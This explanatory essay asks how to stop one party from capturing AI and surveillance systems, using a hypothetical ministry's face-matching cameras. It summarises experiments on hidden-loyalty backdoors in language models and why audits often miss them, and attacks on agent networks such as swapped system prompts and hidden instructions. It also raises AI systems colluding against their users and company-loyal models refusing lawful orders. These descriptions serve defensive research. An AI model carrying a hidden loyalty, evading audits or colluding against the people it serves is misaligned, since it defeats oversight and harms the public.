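Sheshadri and colleagues automated the auditor so they could run many more trials. They made 56 altered models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and could submit ten guesses. With ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. On the models that were hardest to audit, its success rate averaged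 22.2% across all tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

Tools that read the models' internal activity did worse than the best text-based ones, so giving an inspector the weights is not enough. But the best text-based methods can't be used through an ordinary chat window, and an inspector would need the supplier to provide them.

Lamerton and Roger ran the closest experiment to a secretly loyal government model. They trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to encourage violence or sabotage in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did so in about 70% of the intended cases and almost never otherwise. Auditors using fixed sets of test questions found nothing unless they knew the politician's name, and even then no method succeeded more than 17% of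 the time. Auditors of the face-matching system would at least know to suspect the ministry.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms than when they were more common. But the developer holds that data, and an outside auditor can see it only with the developer's permission or under a legal order. Safety training is not a dependable remedy, because in earlier experiments models trained to behave differently under certain conditions still did so after safety training.

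Researchers had deliberately altered all of these laboratory models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow changes may be easier to find than changes that arise more diffusely during training.

### Moving the check into code

Even a model that ranks its instructions correctly 98% of the time gives little protection against its own operator, because the ministry can reword its instructions as often as it likes and needs only one version that makes the model disregard the court. An ordinary program outside the model can check the order instead, and its result doesn't depend on how anyone words their instructions.

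Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight organisations whose AI agents send one another requests with real digital signatures. Each organisation has its own certificate authority. A program of about 350 lines checks the signature, the certificate, and whether the agent's model and system prompt match the approved versions. It also checks each attempt to read or write a database. With these checks, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% across 14 kinds of attack, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

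| Attack | Stopped without the program | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Approved model replaced by another | 0% | 100% |
| Malicious instruction hidden in data | 51% | 52% |

The first column depends on whether the model happened to refuse, and the models were old and small, such as GPT-4o-mini. Newer models would probably refuse more often. But the replacement model was just doing its job, so a better model would not have prevented that problem. The program made almost no difference against instructions hidden in data, because an approved agent with a valid certificate can still read a malicious text. The simulation ran as one process on one computer. Four of the five models that judged the results were also being tested.

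The advantage of code is that people can read it. In the simulation, a certificate's expiry date was stored outside the signed data, so someone could change the date without invalidating the signature. Nguyen and Husain disclose this and say that a full deployment would sign the date too. An inspector could find such a flaw in 350 lines of code and confirm that it had been fixed, but cannot yet do the same for a hidden loyalty in a model's weights.

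But the program also has an owner. Under Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation runs its own checks and keeps its own list of revoked certificates, so the ministry could still shut the courts out. Outsiders also couldn't rely on the test for an altered model or prompt, because it depends on reports from the computer running the agent, and the ministry controls that computer.

If the check stays in the weights, an inspector may need the training data, special ways of prompting the model and permission to retrain it. Researchers in the audits had these because they had made the models. A supplier that had hidden a loyalty for the ministry would have strong reason to refuse this access. Even if a law forced it to cooperate, the inspector might do no better than Taylor and colleagues' auditors.

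It is therefore better to put the check in code, provided someone outside the ministry can compare the running program with an approved copy. If the model still has to carry out the order, such as deleting one person's records, a program can sometimes check the result, for example by searching the database afterwards.

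## Designs that divide or expose control of the root

Even if a plain program checks the court's orders, somebody still holds the keys it trusts, and somebody signs its updates. Engineers can limit these people's power by splitting a key among several people, so that no one can sign without the others. They can also make every signature public, so that misuse is hard to hide.

### Splitting a signing key

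Any k of n key holders can make a threshold signature together, but fewer than k cannot. The method builds on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The person splitting it draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives each custodian one point on the line: (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14). Two points determine a line, so the first two custodians can find the secret by computing 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. One point alone does not reveal the secret, because a line can run through it and any number on the axis. Real systems keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. Requiring three custodians takes a parabola instead of a line, and requiring k takes a curve of degree k − 1.

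If the custodians reassembled a signing key for each use, whoever assembled it could keep a copy. Threshold signing lets them sign without reassembling the key. In the widely used Schnorr scheme, a signer with private key x picks a fresh random number v, computes a number c by hashing the message together with a value derived from v, and publishes c and r = v − cx. Custodians who hold shares of x and v can each compute rᵢ = vᵢ − cxᵢ, and combining these results as before, as 2r₁ − r₂, gives r. The result is an ordinary signature, which the ministry's verifier checks against one public key. If the custodians also generated the key jointly, no person or device ever holds the whole key, whereas the sealed modules at ICANN's ceremonies contain the whole root key.

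The signature often doesn't show which custodians made it, as Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. A court that discovered a forged order might therefore not know whom to dismiss.

### How many custodians should have to sign

Suppose five custodians share the root key for court orders, and an attacker captures each independently with probability 0.1. If an order requires k signatures, the attacker must capture k custodians to forge one, or 6 − k to block one by leaving too few honest custodians to sign. The probability of capturing at least m custodians is the sum of C(5, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁵⁻ʲ for j from m to 5, where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j custodians out of five.

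| Signatures required | Captures needed to forge | Chance of forgery | Captures needed to block | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

A single custodian would give the attacker a 10% chance of forging an order and a 10% chance of blocking one, so 3-of-5 is much better on both counts. Moving to 4-of-5 makes forgery about 19 times less likely but blocking nearly 10 times more likely. The courts could use separate keys for stopping and restarting the cameras. If stopping them took 2 of 5 custodians and restarting them took 4 of 5, the ministry would have about a 0.05% chance of blocking a stop order and the same chance of forging permission to restart, but an attacker would have an 8.1% chance of stopping the cameras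 wrongly.

These numbers hold only if the custodians are independent. If one body appoints three of the five and they follow its orders, the chance of forgery under 3-of-5 is at least the chance of capturing that body. If that chance is also 10%, the total is about 10.8%, slightly worse than with one custodian. Under 4-of-5, the attacker would also need one of the other two custodians, which lowers the chance to about 1.9%. The committee that sets the rules for Brazil's root has twelve seats for ministries, presidential offices and the president's own appointees, so by this measure it offers little more protection than a single custodian would. Shared software causes the same problem, as when a single script error gave eMudhra eight weak keys.

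Custodians can also block a decision by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, held its 2025 election with software that encrypted the votes under a key split among three trustees, all of whom were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, so the IACR had to annul the election, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had evidently worried much more about trustees colluding than about locking themselves out.

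Yung resigned, and the IACR decided to require only two of three trustees in future (Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025)). If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, that change cuts the chance of deadlock from about 3% to 0.03%. It also lets two trustees collude to read the votes. A court's custodians would face the same tradeoff, although they would be signing rather than decrypting.

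### AI chips under a quorum of states

Some researchers want states to control the rules for AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing a security processor into a tamper-proof case with each chip. The processor could verify what the chip does and block forbidden computations. The power to change the processor's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The international version is only a proposal, though companies already use security hardware for some of its features.

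In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how the quorum might operate. During assembly, the factory would install the public keys of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs. The chip would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock itself, so nobody could keep using old rules indefinitely.

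Expiry makes each approver's veto more dangerous, because one state could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules unchanged. The number is hard to choose. If one approver could extend the rules alone, it could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed two of three approvers, any two could threaten the third. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

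Aarne and Petrie defend the veto as protection against abuse. They expect any major state to demand enough votes to block a change, because under a supermajority rule several states could collude to write rules that slowed down a rival's chips. But a veto lets the state most willing to take risks set the level of safety for everyone. A state that secretly found a way around the rules could also refuse to sign the repair and remain the only one free of them. Aarne and Petrie admit that this possibility alone could make such rules unacceptable to many key states. They think an agreement that only verified what each side was doing would probably be more stable, because if one side cheated, the other could respond at once.

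Someone could also compromise the system at the factory by installing different keys or weakening the case. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting inspectors from each major bloc in the factories and thoroughly testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker rigged 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the attacker rigged 100, the chance would be under 10%, and a single rigged device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

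Chip rules would not help the court much. Aarne and Petrie concede that misuse often depends on what people do with a result, which a chip cannot detect. For example, a chip does the same calculation to match a face whether or not a court has banned face matching.

### Federations without a common root

Organisations can also do without a common root. The eight organisations in Nguyen and Husain's simulation exchange the public keys of their certificate authorities and share nothing else. Each authority may certify only its own organisation's agents, and the receiving program rejects any other certificate it issues. Someone who captured an authority could therefore create false agents only for that organisation, whereas on the web they could create false identities for everyone else too.

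When Nguyen and Husain had one authority vouch for an organisation it did not own, the rule against this stopped every attempt. Without the rule, the AI models happened to refuse 75% of the time. All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible because a model usually needs seconds to answer. But the attack tests involved only two of the eight organisations and did not measure how long a real federation would need to recover from a stolen key. With no central authority, recovery requires every member to learn of the theft and act on it.

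Two other proposals keep a central decision-maker. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) represent each grant of authority, from a user to an agent or from one agent to another, as a link in a graph that the system checks whenever an agent acts. They support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial data sets. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by the company ChainIT, describes a payment system that can require approval from several people. Each person approves a hash of the exact transaction, so nobody can change the payee afterwards. In both designs, whoever runs the graph or the payment system's control software decides whether an agent has the approvals it needs.

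In a federation, the organisation receiving a request decides which keys to trust. No higher authority could make the ministry accept a false court's key or stop it from removing the real court's key.

### Public logs

If the courts can't prevent someone from misusing a key, they can still try to detect the misuse. Browsers already rely on Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that Reardon searched for false TrustCor certificates. Each log stores its certificates in a hash tree. In a log with four certificates, the operator hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄). The operator then computes and signs the top hash, H(h₁₂, h₃₄), which would change if any certificate changed.

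The operator proves that the third certificate is in the log by supplying h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone can hash the certificate, combine the result with h₄ and then with h₁₂, and check that the final hash matches the signed top hash. This inclusion proof takes two hashes for four certificates and about 30 for a billion. A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing old ones. If the log grows to eight certificates, the new top hash combines the old one with a hash covering the four new entries. Someone who kept the old top hash needs only that one extra hash to confirm that the first four certificates are still there and unaltered.

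The signed timestamp that Chrome used to cut off Chunghwa and NetLock is a log operator's promise to add a certificate to its log, typically within 24 hours. Monitors read the logs and alert website owners to certificates issued for their domains. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reports that the logs exposed several false certificates from Symantec, a large certificate authority.

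The logs do not stop a false certificate from working. A browser accepts the certificate once it carries the required timestamps, possibly a day before it appears in the log, and often only the website's owner can tell that it is false. If the ministry's verifier required a log entry for every court order, the registrar would soon see a forged order lifting the ban, but the cameras would match faces until she had it cancelled. The log also would not show that the ministry had ignored a genuine stop order, because it records only what the key holders signed.

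Log operators can also cheat, by promising to add a certificate and never doing it, or by showing different versions of the log to different people. None of the browsers for which Treitz found information checks that a certificate is in the log, partly because asking would tell the log operator which sites a person visits. Google checks a random selection of certificates from Chrome users who have agreed to take part. Treitz used an automated proof tool to test whether Certificate Transparency always identifies those responsible for a false certificate. The basic system does so only if the log operator is honest. Checks like Google's can remove that condition, but a proposal for participants to compare their copies of the log cannot.

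Syta and colleagues calculated that an attacker could defeat the system by stealing keys, or coercing signatures, from one certificate authority and two logs. Chrome and Firefox each trust only seven log operators.

### Witnesses who sign first

Witness cosigning makes a statement public before anyone relies on it. An authority sends each statement, such as a certificate, to a group of independent witnesses, who check what they can and add their signatures. Software rejects the statement unless enough witnesses have signed. Someone who stole the authority's key would have to compromise that many witnesses or show the forgery to at least one honest witness.

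Syta and colleagues built a prototype called CoSi, which combines signatures from thousands of witnesses into one, usually under 100 bytes long. Each witness has its own complete key. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree, where each adds its Schnorr response to those from below and passes the total up. In tests on 32 machines with artificial network delays, 8,192 simulated witnesses signed in slightly over two seconds on average. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and threshold signing beyond about 32. Adding CoSi to Google's log software took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

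Cosigning can also stop a log operator from showing different histories to different people. If there are 3f + 1 witnesses, at most f of them are dishonest, and software requires 2f + 1 signatures, then any two groups of signers share at least f + 1 witnesses. At least one of those shared witnesses is honest and would refuse to sign both histories. With 3,001 witnesses, for example, the operator would fail even if 1,000 of them colluded.

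The authority cannot let just anyone become a witness, because an attacker could enrol thousands of false ones, so somebody has to choose the witnesses and put their keys into the software. To guard against collusion, Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into groups, such as regions of the world, and requiring enough signatures from enough groups. The courts could group judges, legislators and outside engineers this way, so that one body could not meet the requirement alone by appointing more people than the others.

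Cosigning has since become part of Merkle Tree Certificates, a draft internet standard that builds certificates directly on a log. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a deployment for mobile-network software. Its cosigners keep full or partial copies of the log and check a consistency proof before they sign each new version. The trust-anchor settings include the cosigners' public keys, so whoever distributes those settings also chooses the cosigners.

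### Witnesses for software updates

For the ministry's cameras, witnesses would be most useful on the update channel, because an update can remove every other protection. Syta and colleagues proposed this use but did not build it. Witnesses could ensure that each version number has only one official file, so a supplier would find it hard to secretly send the ministry a special version. They could also rebuild each program independently, which would probably have exposed the SolarWinds back door unless their own compilers were rigged too.

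A rebuild can take hours. Syta and colleagues think this is acceptable for updates, which come out infrequently. When the delay is not acceptable, they suggest that witnesses sign a file once to confirm they have seen it and again after checking it. If the ministry's system accepted urgent repairs after the first signature, it would get them sooner, but it could also install a back door before the witnesses had checked the file.

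Witnesses could not rebuild a new AI model in the same way, because repeating the training would be very expensive and probably would not produce identical weights. They could sign a hash of the weights, which would let an inspector confirm that the ministry had the version outsiders had tested. That version could still contain a hidden loyalty. Prompts are easier to check, since witnesses can read them. If Grok's servers had rejected any instruction missing from a public log, outsiders could have read the lines behind its July failure before they took effect.

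A supplier might also worry that its witnesses would disappear or demand money for their signatures. Syta and colleagues suggest that a phone could require signatures from half the witnesses for automatic updates, but accept an update with few or none if its owner unlocked the phone and installed it by hand. Witnesses would then gain little from extortion.

That exception is safe on a phone because the witnesses are there to protect its owner. The ministry owns the servers that run the cameras, so the same exception would let it install any verifier it liked. A better fallback would keep the last approved version running and switch the cameras off if the witnesses did not return within a set time. This would give the ministry a reason to keep the witnesses available, although enough of them acting together could shut down the cameras by staying away.

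## Theory: whether some party always has the last word

Witnesses who rebuild an update can expose a hidden back door, unless someone has also rigged the program they use to rebuild it. Every other protection leaves a similar doubt, because someone appoints the custodians and someone writes the log software. Computer scientists, economists and legal philosophers have all worked on versions of this problem. Their answers support a weaker conclusion than the claim that designers can only move the point of capture and never remove it.

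### The regress argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A system accepts an order only after a check, and every check relies on something, such as a key, a rule or a program.
2. Either nothing checks that thing, or a further check does, and the further check relies on something else.
3. No system contains infinitely many checks, so the chain ends at something unchecked.
4. Whoever controls that last thing controls the result.

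In the face-matching example, the court's signature relies on its certificate, the certificate on the national root key, and the root key on the ministry's list of trust anchors. The list relies on the update channel, which relies on the vendor's key inside the machine.

Step 3 assumes that the checks form a chain and never a circle. Step 4 assumes that one party controls the last thing and needs nobody's help to misuse it. It also assumes that there is only one last thing. If a system runs several chains of checks side by side, each chain ends somewhere, but they need not all end in the same place. (Everybody has a mother, but no one woman is the mother of everybody.)

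### Thompson's compiler

The best-known example of the regress in computing concerns compilers, which translate the source code people write into the binary code machines run. A compiler is itself a program, usually translated by an earlier version of the same compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to exploit this in three stages.

The first stage is a program that prints a copy of its own source code, along with any extra material it carries.

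The second stage shows that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source code. To make a C compiler treat \v as a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write into its source that \v is character number 11. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v itself. The new compiler still produces 11, because the previous binary translates \v to 11.

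In the third stage, the attacker adds two instructions to the compiler. One detects when the Unix login program is being compiled and makes it accept an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the other detects when a new version of the compiler is being compiled and adds both instructions to it. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary and deletes both instructions from the source. The source is then clean, but every compiler built from it with the rigged binary is rigged too.

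Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects against this. He could equally have attacked the program that loads other programs, or the microcode inside the processor, where the change would be even harder to find.

Thompson apparently used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, according to *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010). *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes published online, reports instead that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the attack while fixing this. The notes are a weak source, but the story is believable, since hidden code can have bugs like any other code.

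If someone used this attack against the ministry's system, inspectors could approve flawless source code for the verifier, compile it themselves and still get a verifier that accepts a hidden key.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's reply to Thompson relies on a second, unrelated compiler. Here, A is the suspect compiler, s is its published source code, and T is the second compiler.

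1. Compile s with A. The result should be an exact copy of A. This only shows that the process is repeatable, because a rigged compiler would pass too.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result B. The machine code in B will differ from A's, because T translates differently. But if s really is A's source, B should do the same job as A.
3. Compile s with B. Since A and B should translate any program identically, the result should match A bit for bit.

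Steps 2 and 3 don't use A, so hidden code in A cannot affect them. A mismatch at the end means either that A contains something that isn't in its source or that the test went wrong, for example because the compiler gives different results on different runs.

T may itself contain hidden code. The test misses the attack only if that code, or code hidden in the computer T runs on, affects the result in the same way as A's. Wheeler therefore recommends using a second compiler from a different team, preferably on a different kind of processor. An old compiler is better still, because its makers are unlikely to have added hidden code targeting a program that did not yet exist. He demonstrated the method on a small compiler called tcc, with the widely used gcc as T.

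Wheeler's method does not end the regress, since the second compiler, T, also relies on things that nobody has checked. But an attacker can no longer succeed by corrupting just one compiler, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test with a third. Wheeler contrasts his method with having one trusted organisation build the software for everybody, which he says "simply moves the best point of attack".

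The test shows only that the source and the binary match, so it would pass a verifier whose source openly contained a back door. People still have to read the source of every version, because an attacker could add self-copying code to one release and delete it from the source of the next. Reading every version is manageable for a verifier of a few hundred lines. The test does not work on AI models, and neither does rebuilding by witnesses.

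### How many captured members a group can tolerate

If two compilers are better than one, a larger group of independent parties should be better still. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many traitors such a group can tolerate. In the problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent.

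With three generals, one traitor can make agreement impossible. A lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the majority. A group of n generals can tolerate f traitors only if n ≥ 3f + 1, so two traitors require seven generals and three require ten.

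This result assumes that messages arrive, and that receivers know who sent them and can tell when one is missing. It also assumes that the messages are unsigned. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, loyal lieutenants can agree no matter how many traitors there are, because a commander who signs conflicting orders gives them proof that he is a traitor.

The same bound, n ≥ 3f + 1, applies to the cosigning witnesses who approve logs and updates, even though they sign everything, because software relying on them cannot wait for every witness to reply. If f of the n witnesses may stay silent, the software can require at most q = n − f signatures. To rule out conflicting statements, any two groups of signers must share at least f + 1 witnesses, as with the log histories. Two groups of q are certain to share only 2q − n = n − 2f witnesses, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives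 n ≥ 3f + 1.

The designer has to supply the list of members and f, the number of captured members the group must tolerate. A group of seven can tolerate two, but if the ministry appoints three of the seven, the group may exceed that limit on the first day without anyone breaking a rule. When two cabinets each claim to govern, each could assemble its own seven custodians who agree with one another, and the mathematics would not show which seven to obey. Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan. Their method gets loyal members to act on the same order, even if it is unlawful.

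### Guards in a circle

The economist Leonid Hurwicz examined the same regress among people in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He began with the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned husbands that the guards they set over their wives would need guarding too. The second guard would need a third, and so on, but "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

One of his answers was to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three guards are enough for every guard to be watched, so step 3 of the regress argument fails.

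Hurwicz added the condition that being watched must actually make a guard honest. Three guards can watch one another and still agree to share the treasure. He also discussed why guards might behave well. Some act on principle and others out of ambition. In his example of ambition, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs, until higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation that also helped their own careers. Voters can act as the top guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption, while the lowest guardians protect the voters in turn.

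He also observed that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the rules when everyone else breaks them. The same circle of guards could therefore settle into either honesty or corruption.

In the country with the face-matching cameras, the courts restrain the ministry, an inspector chosen by parliament checks the verifier, and voters elect the parliament. But the ministry watches the voters through its cameras. If people stay away from opposition rallies because the cameras might identify them, the ministry weakens the group that is supposed to correct everyone else. The courts therefore need to be able to stop the cameras long before the next election.

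### Where legal authority stops

Courts and parliaments also get their authority through a chain much like a chain of certificates. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced one in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because a minister's order allowed it. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister, and the statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes this last rule valid. Hart called it the rule of recognition and compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which could not itself be checked because it was the standard for checking every other measurement in metres.

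The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued that lawyers must presuppose that the first constitution is to be obeyed. Hart thought the foundation was a fact about behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that, on his account, the rule of recognition exists only because officials use it. Kaplan (2021), in *In Defense of Hart’s Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, states two conditions for a social rule: enough people regularly behave in a certain way, and enough of them treat that behaviour as a standard for judging one another.

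Critics object that facts about what people do and think cannot explain why anyone ought to obey the law, and that the two conditions are too easy to meet. For example, baseball fielders regularly move closer when a weak batter comes up, and people criticise those who don't, yet apparently no rule requires it. Kaplan defends Hart on both points. The first objection matters less here, because control of a system depends on whether officials will obey an order, whatever they ought to do.

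Legal practice can depart far from the formal chain of authority, as it has in Canada. An Act of the British Parliament created the Canadian constitution of 1982, so the formal chain for Canadian law leads back to London. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a British repeal of that Act would have no legal effect in Canada. On Hart's view, this is because Canadian officials no longer treat the British Parliament as a source of their law, much as the English stopped waiting for James II's seal. A verifier that still used the British Parliament's key as its trust anchor would accept the repeal.

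A verifier also depends on human practice, because people have to install and maintain it, but far fewer people are involved. A usurper who wants to change a country's rule of recognition has to win over a large share of its judges, clerks and police. A usurper who wants to change the ministry's trust anchors may only need to win over the few engineers who can send an update.

### Letting the AI system judge the order

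An AI system could be given some of the judgement that those officials exercise. If the minister dismissed the judges overnight under an emergency decree, and their replacements used the court's real key to sign an order restarting the cameras, every signature check would pass. In the opinion piece *Who May Command?*, Nguyen (2026) describes the danger in such cases as a machine that "obeys too well", and argues that lawful form does not make an order legitimate, since sophisticated autocracies also act under law. Nguyen's institutional remedy requires that the people in command answer to those they govern and that no single body control the machinery for stopping and monitoring AI systems.

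A more radical remedy is to let the AI system itself refuse the order. A capable model with access to the news could detect that the judges had lost their posts the night before. Capturing the court's key would then no longer be enough to control the cameras.

But training determines which courts the model treats as legitimate. Whoever shaped that training could make the model accept the replacement judges or reject the real ones as illegitimate, so this remedy moves power from the key holder to the developer. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes the extreme case, in which the police and the army depend on one company's AI, which is loyal to the company's values or its chief executive. The post compares this to a government run by foreign double agents. Even an honest developer could make a mistake that caused every copy of the model to refuse lawful orders.

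The best reply is that the ministry's system doesn't have to depend on one model. Three developers could each supply an independently trained model, and a short program could block any order that two of the three classified as illegitimate. An attacker would have to corrupt at least two of the models to get such an order through, much as an attacker has to corrupt two compilers to defeat Wheeler's test.

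However, models' judgements are harder to compare than compiled code. Wheeler's test has one correct result, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong. Models that nobody has tampered with may still disagree about an emergency decree, just as honest judges do, so disagreement is poor evidence of tampering. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are sound either, because developers train them in broadly similar ways and they may share a mistake.

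Planned Obsolescence raises two further problems. AI systems with harmful goals might cooperate against the people they serve. And if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company with a lead of a few months could have a system that its rivals' models are too weak to check. Keeping several companies at a similar level would help, but a closer race would leave each of them less time for safety work. These arguments are about future systems, and no experiments have tested them yet.

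A panel of models could still be useful if its powers were narrow. It could have the power to delay an order to restart the cameras until a second court confirmed it, but no power over an order to stop them. Someone who corrupted the whole panel could then delay a lawful restart or let an illegitimate one through, but letting one through is no worse than having no panel.

### A final point and a final person

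The regress argument does prove that some trust is always necessary, because at any moment a working system relies on some things that nobody is checking. Capture also remains possible in a weak sense, because no design can stop the people involved if enough of them act together. The same is true of every court and parliament, and it does not follow that one minister could capture the system alone.

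The argument that some party always has the last word seems to prove more than it does because it confuses the point where checking stops with a person who can decide alone what happens there. Hart drew a similar distinction when he rejected the theory that every legal system must contain a sovereign with unlimited power. For example, the United States Constitution provides a supreme test of what counts as law, but Congress has only limited powers.

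If the ministry alone controls the list of trust anchors, it has the last word. Suppose instead that judges divide custody of a separate root among themselves, and every update needs a second signature from someone who has rebuilt it with an unrelated compiler. The system still has points with no higher check, but no one party controls enough of them to rewrite the rules. Its safety depends on how many independent people would have to cooperate to capture it, and on whether anyone else would find out in time to reverse the damage.

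The ministry can get around all of this by buying a second set of cameras with no verifier, because signature checks restrain only the machines that contain them. A finance officer could then stop the ministry by refusing to pay the invoice, an engineer by refusing to install the cameras, or a judge by punishing those who cooperate. If AI systems take over such jobs, fewer people will be able to refuse.
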